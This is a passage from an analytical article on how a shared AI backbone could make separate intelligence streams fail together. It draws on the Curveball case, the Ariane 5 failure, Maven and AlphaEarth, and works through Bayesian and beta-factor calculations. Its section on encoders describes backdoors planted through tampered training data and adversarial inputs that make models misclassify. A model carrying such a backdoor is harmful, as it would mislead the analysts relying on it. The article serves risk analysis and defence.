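# Shared AI models as a common point of failure across intelligence disciplines

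## What are collection disciplines, and why should they fail separately?

A collection discipline is a branch of intelligence named for how it gathers information, such as by photographing things from above, intercepting radio traffic, or talking to people. Intelligence services run several of them side by side. Each can collect information that the others cannot, and they can corroborate one another. Analysts trust a claim more when a satellite photograph and an intercepted call both support it than when it rests on the photograph alone.

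That extra trust depends on the photograph and the call having reached the analyst by separate routes, through different equipment and specialists. A single multimodal AI model, which accepts pictures, sound and text, can process both. If that model has a systematic error, or if somebody has tampered with it, the two reports could agree because of the model, regardless of what is happening on the ground. No public case shows this happening to several intelligence streams at once. The risk to intelligence reports is inferred from laboratory experiments on models of this kind and from what agencies and companies have disclosed about the systems they run.

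### The disciplines and all-source analysis

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets strategy for the US intelligence agencies, lists six disciplines in *What is Intelligence?*. The right-hand column below applies them to an invented case in which a foreign army may be installing missiles in a remote valley.

| Discipline | What it works from | What it might contribute on the valley |
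|---|---|---|
| Imagery (IMINT) | Pictures from cameras, radar and electro-optical sensors | A photograph of a long vehicle beside a new concrete pad |
| Geospatial (GEOINT) | Imagery combined with other geographic information | The pad's position, and the road that links it to a known depot |
| Signals (SIGINT) | Intercepted communications and electronic emissions | A radio call ordering fuel |
| Measurement and signature (MASINT) | Physical traces that identify an object or event | The heat of an engine test |
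| Human (HUMINT) | People, from secret agents to openly interviewed travellers | A construction worker's account |
| Open-source (OSINT) | Press, broadcasts, the internet, commercial databases | A local newspaper's notice that a road has closed |

The boundaries between disciplines are partly bureaucratic. The FBI counts five disciplines, and ODNI's definition of geospatial intelligence includes imagery, so an imagery report and a geospatial report on the same place may well share a photograph. U.S. agencies have mostly divided responsibility along the same lines. The National Security Agency collects and processes signals, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency manages imagery from collection to archiving, and the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees measurement and signature work, but no single agency is in charge of open-source collection.

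A finished report may draw on one discipline or on everything available, which the agencies call all-source analysis. A single-discipline report on the valley might state that imagery shows a vehicle about the length of a missile launcher. An all-source report would also include the fuel order and the newspaper notice, and would probably express more confidence because it had all three. Here, a *stream* means the data of one discipline and the processing that turns it into a report. *Corroboration* means the confidence gained when two or more streams agree but could have disagreed.

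The most important words in that definition are "could have disagreed". *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), which grew out of articles for internal use at the CIA, warns in the chapter *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence* that reports can be consistent merely because they are redundant, and that many such reports may inform an analyst no better than one. The US Army has a similar condition in its grading scale. According to the field manual's table, reproduced in the Wikipedia article *Intelligence source and information reliability*, information gets the top credibility grade only if independent sources confirm it.

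### Three layers of independence

Information passes through at least three layers before it becomes a judgement, and two streams can be independent at one layer but joined at another.

The bottom layer is the physical phenomenon and the sensor that records it. A camera records sunlight reflected from a steel tube, while a radio receiver picks up radio waves, so cloud that blocks the camera doesn't affect the receiver. Independence can still fail at this layer if two disciplines rely on the same evidence. Suppose an informant reports that the site is active because he saw lorries arriving, and a satellite photograph shows the same lorries. The lorries may only be carrying cement, in which case both reports could be wrong. An adversary can also stage the phenomenon. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies' Operation Fortitude used several kinds of source at once to mislead the German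 High Command about where they would land, although deception on that scale is rare and expensive.

The next step is processing, which *How the IC Works*, the US Intelligence Community's public guide, treats as separate from collection and analysis. The guide includes processing imagery, decoding messages and translating broadcasts in this step. The product is something an analyst can read, such as a line noting a twelve-metre vehicle or an English transcript of the call. When a photo interpreter and a linguist do this work, they have different training and tend to make different mistakes. If the photo interpreter mistakes a grain silo for a launcher, that error does not cause the linguist to mistranslate the call.

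In the last stage, analysts judge what the processed material means. They have never been very independent of one another, since they read each other's drafts and tend to start from the same assumptions.

A shared model removes independence at the processing layer. Collection stays independent because the camera still records light, the receiver still records radio waves, and the software does not connect them. Whether human judgement stays independent depends on how analysts work. An analyst who looks at the photograph and listens to the recording can still notice that the model got one of them wrong. If the analyst reads only the model's summaries, they have no separate view of either, and independence is in practice lost at two of the three layers.

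### Curveball

Corroboration failed badly before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with no AI involved. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the US agencies' joint assessment, stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, largely because the agencies believed it had mobile plants for making them. Post-war searches found neither the weapons nor the plants. The Silberman-Robb Commission (2005), a presidential inquiry, concluded in *Case Study*, its chapter on Iraq, that the claim about mobile plants rested almost exclusively on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. A foreign intelligence service controlled access to him and refused to let the Americans question him. It passed the results of its own interviews to the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's human-intelligence arm, which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September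 2001.

The estimate attributed the claim to multiple sources, which was nominally true, since three other people had each supplied one report of mobile facilities. One, an asylum seeker, recanted in October 2003. Another came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. Defense HUMINT issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but nobody withdrew his report, and analysts were using it again by July. The third had described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars.

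The commission did not find that these men had copied Curveball, and the CIA's post-war investigations turned up no evidence that the exile group had coached him. But the sources shared a channel and were read by the same analysts. Reports from at least three of the four reached Washington through Defense HUMINT, which saw itself as merely a "conduit" for Curveball's reports, with no duty to check them. The analysts already expected to find a weapons programme and gave weight to what fitted. So the sources may well have been separate when their reports were collected, and the damage came later, when the reports were handled and judged.

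Some of the apparent confirmation of Curveball's account did little to test it. A CIA memorandum of December 2002 listed in his favour that technical intelligence had confirmed the existence and layout of facilities he described, but those facilities would have been there whether or not anyone was making biological agents in them. The day before the memorandum, a CIA officer who distrusted him had objected that this sort of evidence established only that he had been to the place, and that some of his knowledge might have come from published material.

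The number of reports also misled people. The commission observed that a run of reports on one topic in the President's Daily Brief leaves "an impression of confirming evidence" even when they all come from a single source. A CIA division chief who had heard that Curveball might be a fabricator told the commission he had thought it "no big deal". He assumed that other streams of intelligence supported the claim and could not imagine that Curveball was "it".

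One stream, satellite imagery, did contradict Curveball's account. It showed a wall across the path his trailers supposedly took at a site he had placed in the programme. Two foreign services pointed this out in 2001, but American analysts set it aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites. When the CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew everything he had reported.

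The imagery stream worked, but people overruled it. It could work because the interpretation of the photographs did not depend on the interviews with Curveball. If one model had processed both, with an error that affected both, it might have missed the wall that people explained away.

### Encoders, embeddings and backbones

A computer stores the photograph, the recording of the radio call and the newspaper paragraph from the valley as pixel values, sound samples and character codes, and nothing connects them in that raw form. An *encoder* is the part of a model that turns such an input into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, which is typically several hundred or a few thousand numbers long. Training makes the encoder give similar embeddings to inputs with similar meanings. Two photographs of launchers in different light may differ at almost every pixel but still have similar embeddings.

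In a *shared embedding space* the same holds across kinds of input. Engineers commonly build one by training an image encoder and a text encoder together on a very large number of captioned pictures. They adjust both so that each picture's embedding moves towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Afterwards a photograph of a launcher and the words "missile launcher" nearly coincide. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

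$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

This equals 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, which roughly means "unrelated". In an invented example with two numbers per embedding, the photograph is (0.8, 0.6), "missile launcher" is (0.6, 0.8) and "grain silo" is (−0.6, 0.8). The photograph scores 0.96 against "missile launcher" and 0 against "grain silo", so a search for launchers will return it.

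Training a good encoder from nothing is costly, so most organisations don't. They start from a *foundation model*, a large model that somebody has trained once on broad data, and reuse its pretrained part, the *backbone*. On top they put a comparatively small addition for each *downstream task*, such as labelling vehicles, sorting transcripts by subject or drafting reports. The valley's three streams might therefore run in three programs with different names, from different contractors, and have the same backbone inside. (How often real agencies work this way is a separate matter.)

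A backbone can be wrong by accident, because of gaps or biases in its training data. Someone can also cause errors deliberately, in two main ways.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Given an input *x* and an encoder *f*, it is a second input *x′* within a small distance *ε* of *x* whose embedding *f*(*x′*) lands far from *f*(*x*), or close to a target the attacker chose. In the toy case, the altered photograph still looks like a launcher to a person, but its embedding is now near (−0.6, 0.8), so the software files it under silos. The model has not changed, and every other photograph is classified as before. Such an alteration sometimes also works on a model, task or kind of input it was not designed for, which researchers call *transfer*.

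A *backdoor*, by contrast, is a hidden behaviour that somebody has planted in the model, for instance by tampering with training data, and that a particular trigger sets off. An encoder with a backdoor might handle every ordinary photograph correctly but place any photograph containing a certain painted pattern among the silos. Accuracy tests will miss this unless the test photographs happen to include the pattern. Because the flaw is in the backbone, everybody who builds on that backbone may get a copy, though only experiments can show whether the behaviour survives the later training.

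### Common-mode failure

In engineering, a *common-mode failure*, or common-cause failure, is the failure of several supposedly independent components from one shared cause. Such a failure ended the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 on 4 June 1996.

The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measure its attitude and its movement through space. One was active and the other ran alongside as a back-up. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), they had identical hardware and software. The software was practically the same as Ariane 4's, and it included an alignment routine that kept running after lift-off, when it served no purpose. About 37 seconds into the flight, this routine had to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number was too large because Ariane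 5 builds up horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4 did. The active unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The flight computer could not switch to the back-up, which had shut down for the same reason one data cycle (72 milliseconds) earlier. The computer then treated diagnostic output from the active unit as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up.

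Neither unit was physically faulty. The board blamed, among other things, the Ariane programme's habit of guarding only against random hardware faults. A duplicate protects well against those, because if each unit breaks at random on one flight in a thousand, both break on one flight in a million. It doesn't protect against a design error, because both units contain the same error.

A joint failure is less certain for intelligence streams than it was for the Ariane units, but it would be harder to notice. The two units received practically the same input, whereas a photograph and a radio recording are very different, so a flaw triggered by one may not be triggered by the other. The Ariane units also stopped and signalled that they had stopped. An encoder returns an embedding for any input and gives no warning when the embedding is wrong.

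Two streams falsely corroborate each other only when they are wrong about the same claim and in the same direction. If a model labels the launcher a grain silo and also garbles a place name in the transcript, it has made two errors, but the resulting reports don't support each other, and the mismatch might warn an alert analyst. The greater danger is that the model interprets a photograph, a radio call and a newspaper paragraph all as evidence of a grain depot, or all as evidence of a missile site that isn't there.

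To find out whether a common model makes separate streams err together in this sense when nobody is interfering, researchers have to measure how often models with a common base make the same mistakes. Finding out whether an adversary can cause such errors on purpose requires different evidence. Altering a photograph does nothing to a radio recording, so the attacker would have to tamper with material in each stream, or find or plant a flaw in the common part that more than one kind of input can trigger.

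## How far do the disciplines already share models?

Public accounts of US military and intelligence work describe a common software platform and, until 2026, one company's language model on classified networks. They do not describe two disciplines using the same encoder to interpret raw sensor data. But researchers have built models that would make this possible, and a former chief AI officer of the agency that manages American satellite imagery has argued for building one deliberately.

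### Four degrees of sharing

Streams can share more or less of a model. The table below shows four cases, using the photograph, the radio call and the newspaper paragraph from the invented valley. In the formulas, $x_i$ is the material of stream *i*, *f* is an encoder, *h* is the smaller task model on top of it, and *g* is a complete model that does both jobs. A subscript on *f* or *h* means each stream has its own.

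| Degree | What the streams have in common | Formula | In the valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general model | Everything, from the encoders to the wording of the report | $g(x_i)$ | An analyst gives all three items to the same multimodal assistant |
| Shared encoder | The encoder, but not the task models | $h_i(f(x_i))$ | Two contractors build a vehicle detector and a radio classifier on the same downloaded encoder |
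| Shared embedding space | The space, and the paired examples that aligned the encoders | $h_i(f_i(x_i))$, where $f_i(x_i)\approx f_j(x_j)$ for the same object | One search for "missile launcher" returns the photograph, the call and the paragraph |
| Common ancestry | An earlier model, or training data | $h_i(f_i(x_i))$, where every $f_i$ comes from the same starting model or data | Two agencies retrain their own copies of a public model and run them separately |

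With one general model, the same *weights* (the numbers that training adjusts) produce every report. A simpler danger is that if an analyst puts the photograph and the transcript into one conversation, the model may interpret the photograph in light of the transcript. The two readings would then depend on each other even if the model had no flaw.

Imagery and signals analysis can share an encoder because a radio receiver's output can be turned into a picture. In *RF-GPT*, Zou, Tian and colleagues (2026) divided a receiver's raw samples into short stretches of time and calculated how much energy each stretch held at each frequency. They plotted the results as a spectrogram, with time on one axis and frequency on the other, in which a transmission appears as a patch or stripe. They passed the spectrogram to an image encoder already trained on ordinary pictures, then passed the encoder's output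 to a language model that answered questions about the signal.

The borrowed parts needed further training, for which Zou and colleagues used about 120,000 artificial radio scenes and 625,000 example instructions. The system could then recognise types of wireless technology and count the users of a Wi-Fi network. General models without the radio training mostly failed. The work is meant for telecommunications engineers, and the spectrogram discards some phase information that certain tasks need. Still, an imagery office and a signals office could start from the same image encoder in this way without either intending it.

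A signals agency could also avoid image encoders by using a backbone trained on raw radio samples. In *Radio-FM*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained one on 15 datasets and got the best results on 13 of 15 tests. The tests included recognising radar waveforms and identifying individual transmitters. But the agency's radar and communications reports would then share a backbone, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than it appears.

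The encoders in a shared embedding space have separate weights but share the training that aligned them. If the training captions mislabeled a certain radar trailer as a water tanker, the image encoder would learn to place photographs of the trailer near those of tankers, and the text encoder would learn to place descriptions of the trailer in the same area.

Shared training data is the easiest kind of sharing to miss. *LatentWave* (2026) and *Scaling of Wireless Foundation Models via Representation Diversity and Multi-Branch Architectures* (2026) present two differently designed models for wireless signals. Both models learned from four unlabelled datasets totalling about 25,000 samples, including 3,200 private spectrograms of Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile-phone signals. *Multimodal Wireless Foundation Models* (2025) describes a third model, which also learned from 3,200 spectrograms of the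 same signal types in the same frequency range. All three models probably learned from the same recordings. A buyer who chose two of them to get independent results would have to compare the papers' descriptions of training data to discover the overlap.

### AlphaEarth Foundations

A model that combines data from several kinds of sensor is already in wide civilian use. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEarth Foundations helps map our planet in unprecedented detail* (2025) announced the model on 30 July 2025 and lists optical satellite images, radar, laser measurements of height and climate simulations among its public sources. The model uses these to produce an embedding of 64 numbers for every ten-metre square of the world's land and coastal waters. Google publishes a new set of embeddings for each year.

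*AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which each source has its own small encoder that converts its data into a common form. The main body of the model, shared by all sources, then combines the data across space and time into one embedding. During training, further components are trained to reconstruct the original measurements from that embedding, which forces it to retain some information from every sensor. Training also aligns the embeddings with text, using Wikipedia articles tied to a location and records of where people have observed particular species. AlphaEarth therefore has a shared embedding space and, after the source-specific encoders, a shared encoder.

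AlphaEarth's users work from its published embeddings without retraining the model. To map oil-palm plantations, for example, a map-maker supplies some labelled examples and fits a simple classifier to the embeddings. Brown and colleagues tested the embeddings on 15 tasks from 11 public datasets, including identifying crop and tree types and estimating evaporation. With up to a few hundred examples per class, AlphaEarth's errors were on average about 23.9% smaller than those of the next-best method. With only one example per class, the advantage fell to about 4%. More than 50 organisations tried the embeddings before release.

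Radar and optical evidence end up in the same 64 numbers, which matters for corroboration because a user who has only the embedding cannot separate one from the other. The model can reconstruct a radar measurement, but it does so from the combined data. Brown and colleagues also designed the model to describe periods when no sensor observed the place, by interpolating between earlier and later observations or extrapolating from them. This is useful for following a forest through a cloudy season, but an analyst studying a missile site could mistake the result for a new observation.

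Everyone who builds on the embeddings also depends on Google's choices. In November 2025 Google released a new version, which included a 2017 layer regenerated with additional radar data. The changes generally improved the embeddings, but a mistake would have reached everyone who adopted the new version.

### Munsell's proposal

Mark Munsell wants the United States to build a classified counterpart. He argued for it in *Modeling the Earth with AI is Now a Strategic Intelligence Imperative*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site. The article refers to July 2025 as "earlier this year" and to "this past November", so he must have written it in December 2025. The site lists him as a former chief technology officer and chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). NGA announced his appointment as chief AI officer, which put him in charge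 of coordinating and integrating the agency's AI work.

Munsell calls the model a National Geospatial-Intelligence Embedding Model. It would take in all of NGA's holdings: photographs, radar images, infrared and other spectral imagery, and maps of roads, borders and terrain. He also wants it to include the millions of intelligence reports, analysts' notes and finished assessments that the agencies have written. As in AlphaEarth, every point on Earth would get a vector of 64 numbers or more.

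His main example is a T-72 tank. He writes that a radar image of the tank, a photograph of it and a written report that mentions it should "all map to nearly the same mathematical vector", which would make the model a "universal translator" between kinds of data.

Munsell's case is strongest on camouflage. A net may hide a surface-to-air missile site from an optical camera, but the site still reflects radar and gives off heat. Munsell conjectures that some of the numbers in the embedding would come to respond to such sites whether or not they were visible in the photograph. He is encouraged by an accidental discovery in AlphaEarth, where researchers found that one of the 64 numbers, dimension 27, had become specific to airports.

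He has other uses in mind too. An analyst could type a sentence about suspected aircraft shelters near a ridge and have the model search the globe for places that fit, including places nobody had labelled. Subtracting one year's embedding from another's could reveal that a factory had started to give off heat, before anyone noticed a visible change. Combining terrain, gravity and surface data might reveal underground facilities.

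AlphaEarth is closer to the model Munsell proposes than he suggests. He describes its training data as primarily commercial optical imagery, but Google DeepMind says it includes radar, laser and climate data from public sources. Munsell's model would add secret data, more kinds of sensor and, above all, intelligence reports.

The camouflage example is a good argument for combining sensors. The camera, the radar and the heat sensor respond to different physical properties, so a model that uses all three should reach a better estimate than one that uses only the camera. But that model produces only one estimate. If the analyst then uses it to compare the photograph with the radar image, finding their vectors close together adds little evidence, because the model was trained to bring them together. Munsell does not discuss how his model would affect corroboration.

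Intelligence reports contain information from informants and intercepts, so the text would bring human and signals intelligence into the same space as the images. It would also bring in mistaken reports. Unless someone removed them, the "millions of intelligence reports" would include the almost 100 that came from Curveball, and the model might learn from them what a mobile weapons plant looks like.

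No public document indicates that NGA has adopted the proposal.

### Maven is a shared platform

Much of the US military now uses Maven Smart System to view intelligence, select targets and track strikes. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Its main contractor is the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map that combines drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

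Analysts used to collect this material from separate systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" of them (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Every US combatant command uses it. Another Pentagon official, James Mazol, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The following month, the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

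None of these figures measures how far the streams share a model. A vehicle detection and an intercepted call can appear side by side on Maven's map even though entirely different software produced them. The platform could still introduce an error, for instance by converting coordinates wrongly and placing both in the wrong valley, but it does not determine whether the vehicle is a launcher or what the caller said.

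Models make those decisions, and CSIS describes two layers of models. In the lower layer, computer-vision models look for objects in satellite images and drone video and mark each with a yellow box. NGA took over production of these models after the Pentagon divided responsibility for the project in 2022. In the upper layer, language models answer questions, process documents that users upload and suggest courses of action. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at NGA until 2025, said that a language model could find patterns over time in thousands of the vision models' detections.

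Until 2026 Anthropic's Claude supplied Maven's upper layer, so the streams on Maven did share a model. According to the published description, though, Claude worked mostly on material that other software had already interpreted. A shared report-writing model like this fails differently from a shared sensor encoder. If the language model overlooks a launcher in a long list of detections, the yellow box marking it is still on the photograph, where an analyst can find it. If a vision model instead labels the launcher a grain silo, the language model receives the word "silo", and the mistake passes into the report however well the language model works. An encoder shared by imagery and signals could put that kind of mistake into both streams before any report is written.

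The difference matters less if nobody checks what the summary is based on. Tom's Hardware reported that Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026, with no human involvement in that particular product.

The two layers could also merge. General models now accept pictures as well as text, so a user could in principle give one a satellite photograph directly. In Palantir's demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, a language model works on detections from drones and from outside AI systems. The demonstrations don't show whether Maven's users also give the model raw imagery.

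### From one vendor to several

The Pentagon has since changed suppliers, after a contract dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who called it a mistake that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model". In September 2026 he said the transition of classified systems was about 90% complete, and that the work on Maven had finished months earlier. Maven's users had moved to OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

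Michael wanted several models because he worried that a sole supplier might fall behind its competitors and leave the military with a worse product. Correlated errors had little to do with his reasoning. A choice of models protects the military from depending on a lagging supplier, but it can make the streams more independent only if different streams actually use different models.

OpenAI and xAI now also supply GenAI.mil, a portal that the Pentagon launched in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. Google's Gemini was available first. ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Both are authorised for sensitive but unclassified data, so secret satellite images and intercepts do not belong on the portal, though open-source material could.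 The announcement of ChatGPT mentioned planning, policy, logistics and administration.

It may still have a considerable influence on how people write. One official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that staff must run a product through AI at least once before bringing it in. If several offices adopted that rule and favoured the same model, their reports could share omissions and phrasing even though each office had collected its own evidence.

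### Signals agencies and allied services

The National Security Agency (NSA) has said that it wants a wide choice of models, but it has not said how it uses them. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He did not name the models the agency already had. "Access" could mean using a company's own service, running a copy inside a government network or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. A June 2026 presidential directive encouraged the national security agencies to buy from a diverse group of suppliers.

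In Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, David Imbordino, head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, discusses using AI to sort through far more of what the agency collects, including foreign communications and emissions from radars and weapons. He does not say there whether one model would handle both speech and radar pulses, or whether it would be connected in any way to the models NGA uses on images.

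Two allied countries appear to have had access to the same model. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, and that its British counterparts had access through the UK's AI Security Institute. But the publicly known American use is in cybersecurity, such as testing the defences of military networks, and is not evidence that either country uses Mythos to interpret intercepts.

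Some NATO allies use Maven, and Stanley has said that the Pentagon works with the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) on what they need from AI. This work could lead allies to buy the same models. A British report and an American one might then agree because both relied on the same model, as two streams inside one agency might. The work could equally amount to advice on procurement.

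Outsiders have little information about how intelligence services use AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026), the campaign group Privacy International tried to establish this, mainly for Britain, and had to rely on leaks, procurement notices and officials' speeches. It concluded that the use was almost entirely secret.

Public accounts of Maven do not name the backbone of NGA's vision models, and NSA officials have not named one for their work on intercepts. Without both names, nobody outside can tell whether the two derive from the same model. The agencies may not always know either, if a contractor supplies a finished product. When NGA made Munsell its chief AI officer, it asked him to create an inventory of AI, but such an inventory would reveal a shared backbone only if it recorded the model underneath each product.

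## How much is agreement worth when errors are correlated?

If an analyst learns that the three streams on the valley share a backbone, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seemed, though probably still some evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can show how much weaker if the analyst can estimate how often the streams are wrong together.

### The same three reports, with and without independence

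Say that each stream reports a missile site in 80% of the valleys that have one (its hit rate) and in 5% of the valleys that don't (its false-alarm rate). Before any report arrives, the analyst gives this valley a 1% chance of holding a site, which is odds of 1 to 99. All these numbers are invented. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{site}\mid\text{reports})}{P(\text{no site}\mid\text{reports})}=\frac{P(\text{site})}{P(\text{no site})}\times\frac{P(\text{reports}\mid\text{site})}{P(\text{reports}\mid\text{no site})}$$

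The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the reports are if the site exists than if it doesn't. For one report it is 0.8/0.05 = 16. That raises the odds to 16 to 99, or a probability of about 14%. A single report from a fairly good stream leaves the site improbable, because far more valleys are empty than contain a site, and the empty ones can set off false alarms.

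If the streams are independent, their ratios multiply. All three report a real site with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and one that isn't there with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125, so the ratio is 4,096 and the probability of a site rises to about 98%. "Independent" here means that once you know whether there is a site, knowing one stream's report doesn't help you predict the others. The three reports will still tend to agree, because real missiles set off all of them.

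Three streams that are always right together and wrong together amount to one stream, so their agreement leaves the probability at 14%. Nearly all of the difference between that and the 98% for independent streams comes from false alarms. Going from identical to independent streams lowers the chance of three hits only from 0.8 to 0.512, but it cuts the chance of three false alarms by a factor of 400. The chance of three false alarms is also the hardest number to observe, because independent streams would all raise one in only one empty valley in 8,000.

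### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers use the *beta-factor model* as a simple way to quantify shared failures. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from a common cause that makes all the components fail at once, and that the rest are independent. Suppose ten components each fail once in a hundred demands. If their failures are all independent, the probability that all ten fail together is 10⁻²⁰. If 1% of each component's failures come from a common cause, the probability is about 10⁻⁴.

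For the valley, let β be 0.1, so that one false alarm in ten is common to all three streams. The common part of the false-alarm rate is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and the independent part is 0.045. Ignoring a tiny overlap, the chance that all three report a site that isn't there is

$$\beta f+\big((1-\beta)f\big)^3=0.005+0.045^3\approx 0.0051$$

where *f* is the false-alarm rate of one stream. With hits still independent, the likelihood ratio is about 100 and the probability of a site is about 50%. Near-certainty has become a coin toss, although nine false alarms in ten are as independent as before.

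The independent part contributes only 0.00009 to that total, so making each stream's own errors rarer would hardly help. To get back to 95%, β would have to fall to about 0.003. (A shared model would presumably share misses as well as false alarms. If a tenth of the misses are common too, the probability rises only to about 52%.)

### When a third witness adds nothing

Now assume that errors are independent again, but that when the valley is empty, there is a 1% chance an adversary has mounted an attack that makes all three streams report a site. The chance of three false reports becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125, or about 0.0101. The likelihood ratio is then about 51, and the probability of a site is about 34%.

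The table shows what happens with more or fewer streams, all of which report a site.

| Streams in agreement | Independent errors | β = 0.1 | Independent errors and a 1% chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 12% |
| 2 | 72% | 48% | 34% |
| 3 | 98% | 50% | 34% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 45% | 29% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 40% | 25% |

When the streams share a common cause of error, agreement from a third stream adds almost nothing, and agreement from a fourth makes the site *less* likely to be real. This is because each stream misses one real site in five, so all five report a real site only a third of the time, whereas a common failure makes them all agree every time. The probability would fall more slowly if something also made the streams tend to detect the same real sites.

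*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works through this effect for police line-ups. In its example, a witness at an unbiased line-up picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. A few line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and there every witness has a 90% chance of picking him whether or not he is guilty. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the prior probability of guilt is one half, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

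A dissenting stream can therefore be reassuring. In the valley with the 1% chance of attack, two reports of a site and one of nothing give a probability of about 35% that there is a site. This is slightly higher than with three reports of a site, because the attack as defined would have fooled all three streams. An analyst might reasonably object to building a procedure on this, since an attacker who knew of it could leave one stream alone.

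### The effective number of sources

A common shorthand for dependence is the *effective number of sources*:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the actual number of sources and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The formula assumes that ρ is the same for every pair. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used the formula to estimate that nine language models judging the same material were worth 2.18 independent ones.

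The formula comes from averaging estimates. Suppose three systems each estimate the length of the vehicle in the valley, with equally large errors. If ρ is 0.5, their average is as precise as the average of 1.5 independent estimates. Adding more systems of the same kind can never raise that number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) likewise shows that, when errors follow a joint normal distribution, a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones.

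The effective number of streams measures the precision of an average, and it can badly overstate the worth of a unanimous yes. With β = 0.1, the correlation between two streams' false alarms is only about 0.096, which gives 2.5 effective streams out of three. But agreement among all three has a likelihood ratio of 100, equivalent to about 1.7 independent streams. With the 1% chance of attack, the formula gives 2.3 streams, while the agreement is worth only 1.4. The correlation ρ describes pairs of streams, so it doesn't determine how often all of them fail at once.

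### Why separately built systems fail together

So far the common cause has been an assumption. Software engineers found a real one when they tried to make programs reliable through *N-version programming*. Several teams write the same program without talking to each other, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The engineers hoped that the teams would make different mistakes.

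Eckhardt and Lee (1985), at NASA's Langley Research Center, showed why this fails even if the teams are perfectly isolated. Let θ(*x*) be the difficulty of an input *x*, meaning the probability that a program chosen at random from all those that teams might write would fail on it. Two independently written programs both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all the inputs that might come up, this gives

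$$E[\theta^2]=(E[\theta])^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the rate at which both programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second term is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. In practice some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one and the other program is more likely to fail too.

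*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a toy example with five possible inputs. The chance that a randomly chosen program fails on an input ranges from 0 to 0.7, depending on the input, and such a program fails 0.58% of the time overall. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about 3 times in 100,000. In the example they fail together about 370 times in 100,000, more than a hundred times as often.

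The same thing can happen in the valley without any shared software. Suppose one empty valley in twenty holds an army construction unit, which has long trailers, orders fuel by radio and closes roads. Each stream mistakes such a unit for a missile site 60% of the time and gives a false alarm in about 2% of other empty valleys, so its overall false-alarm rate is still 5%. All three are wrong together in about 1.1% of empty valleys, nearly always because of the construction units. When all three report a missile site, the probability that one is there is only 32%, slightly lower than with the 1% attack. A shared model should therefore be compared with separate models that already have some errors in common, and replacing one model with three would not restore the 98% probability.

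Littlewood and Miller extended the result in 1989 to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods, A and B, for instance in different languages or with different kinds of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure rate becomes

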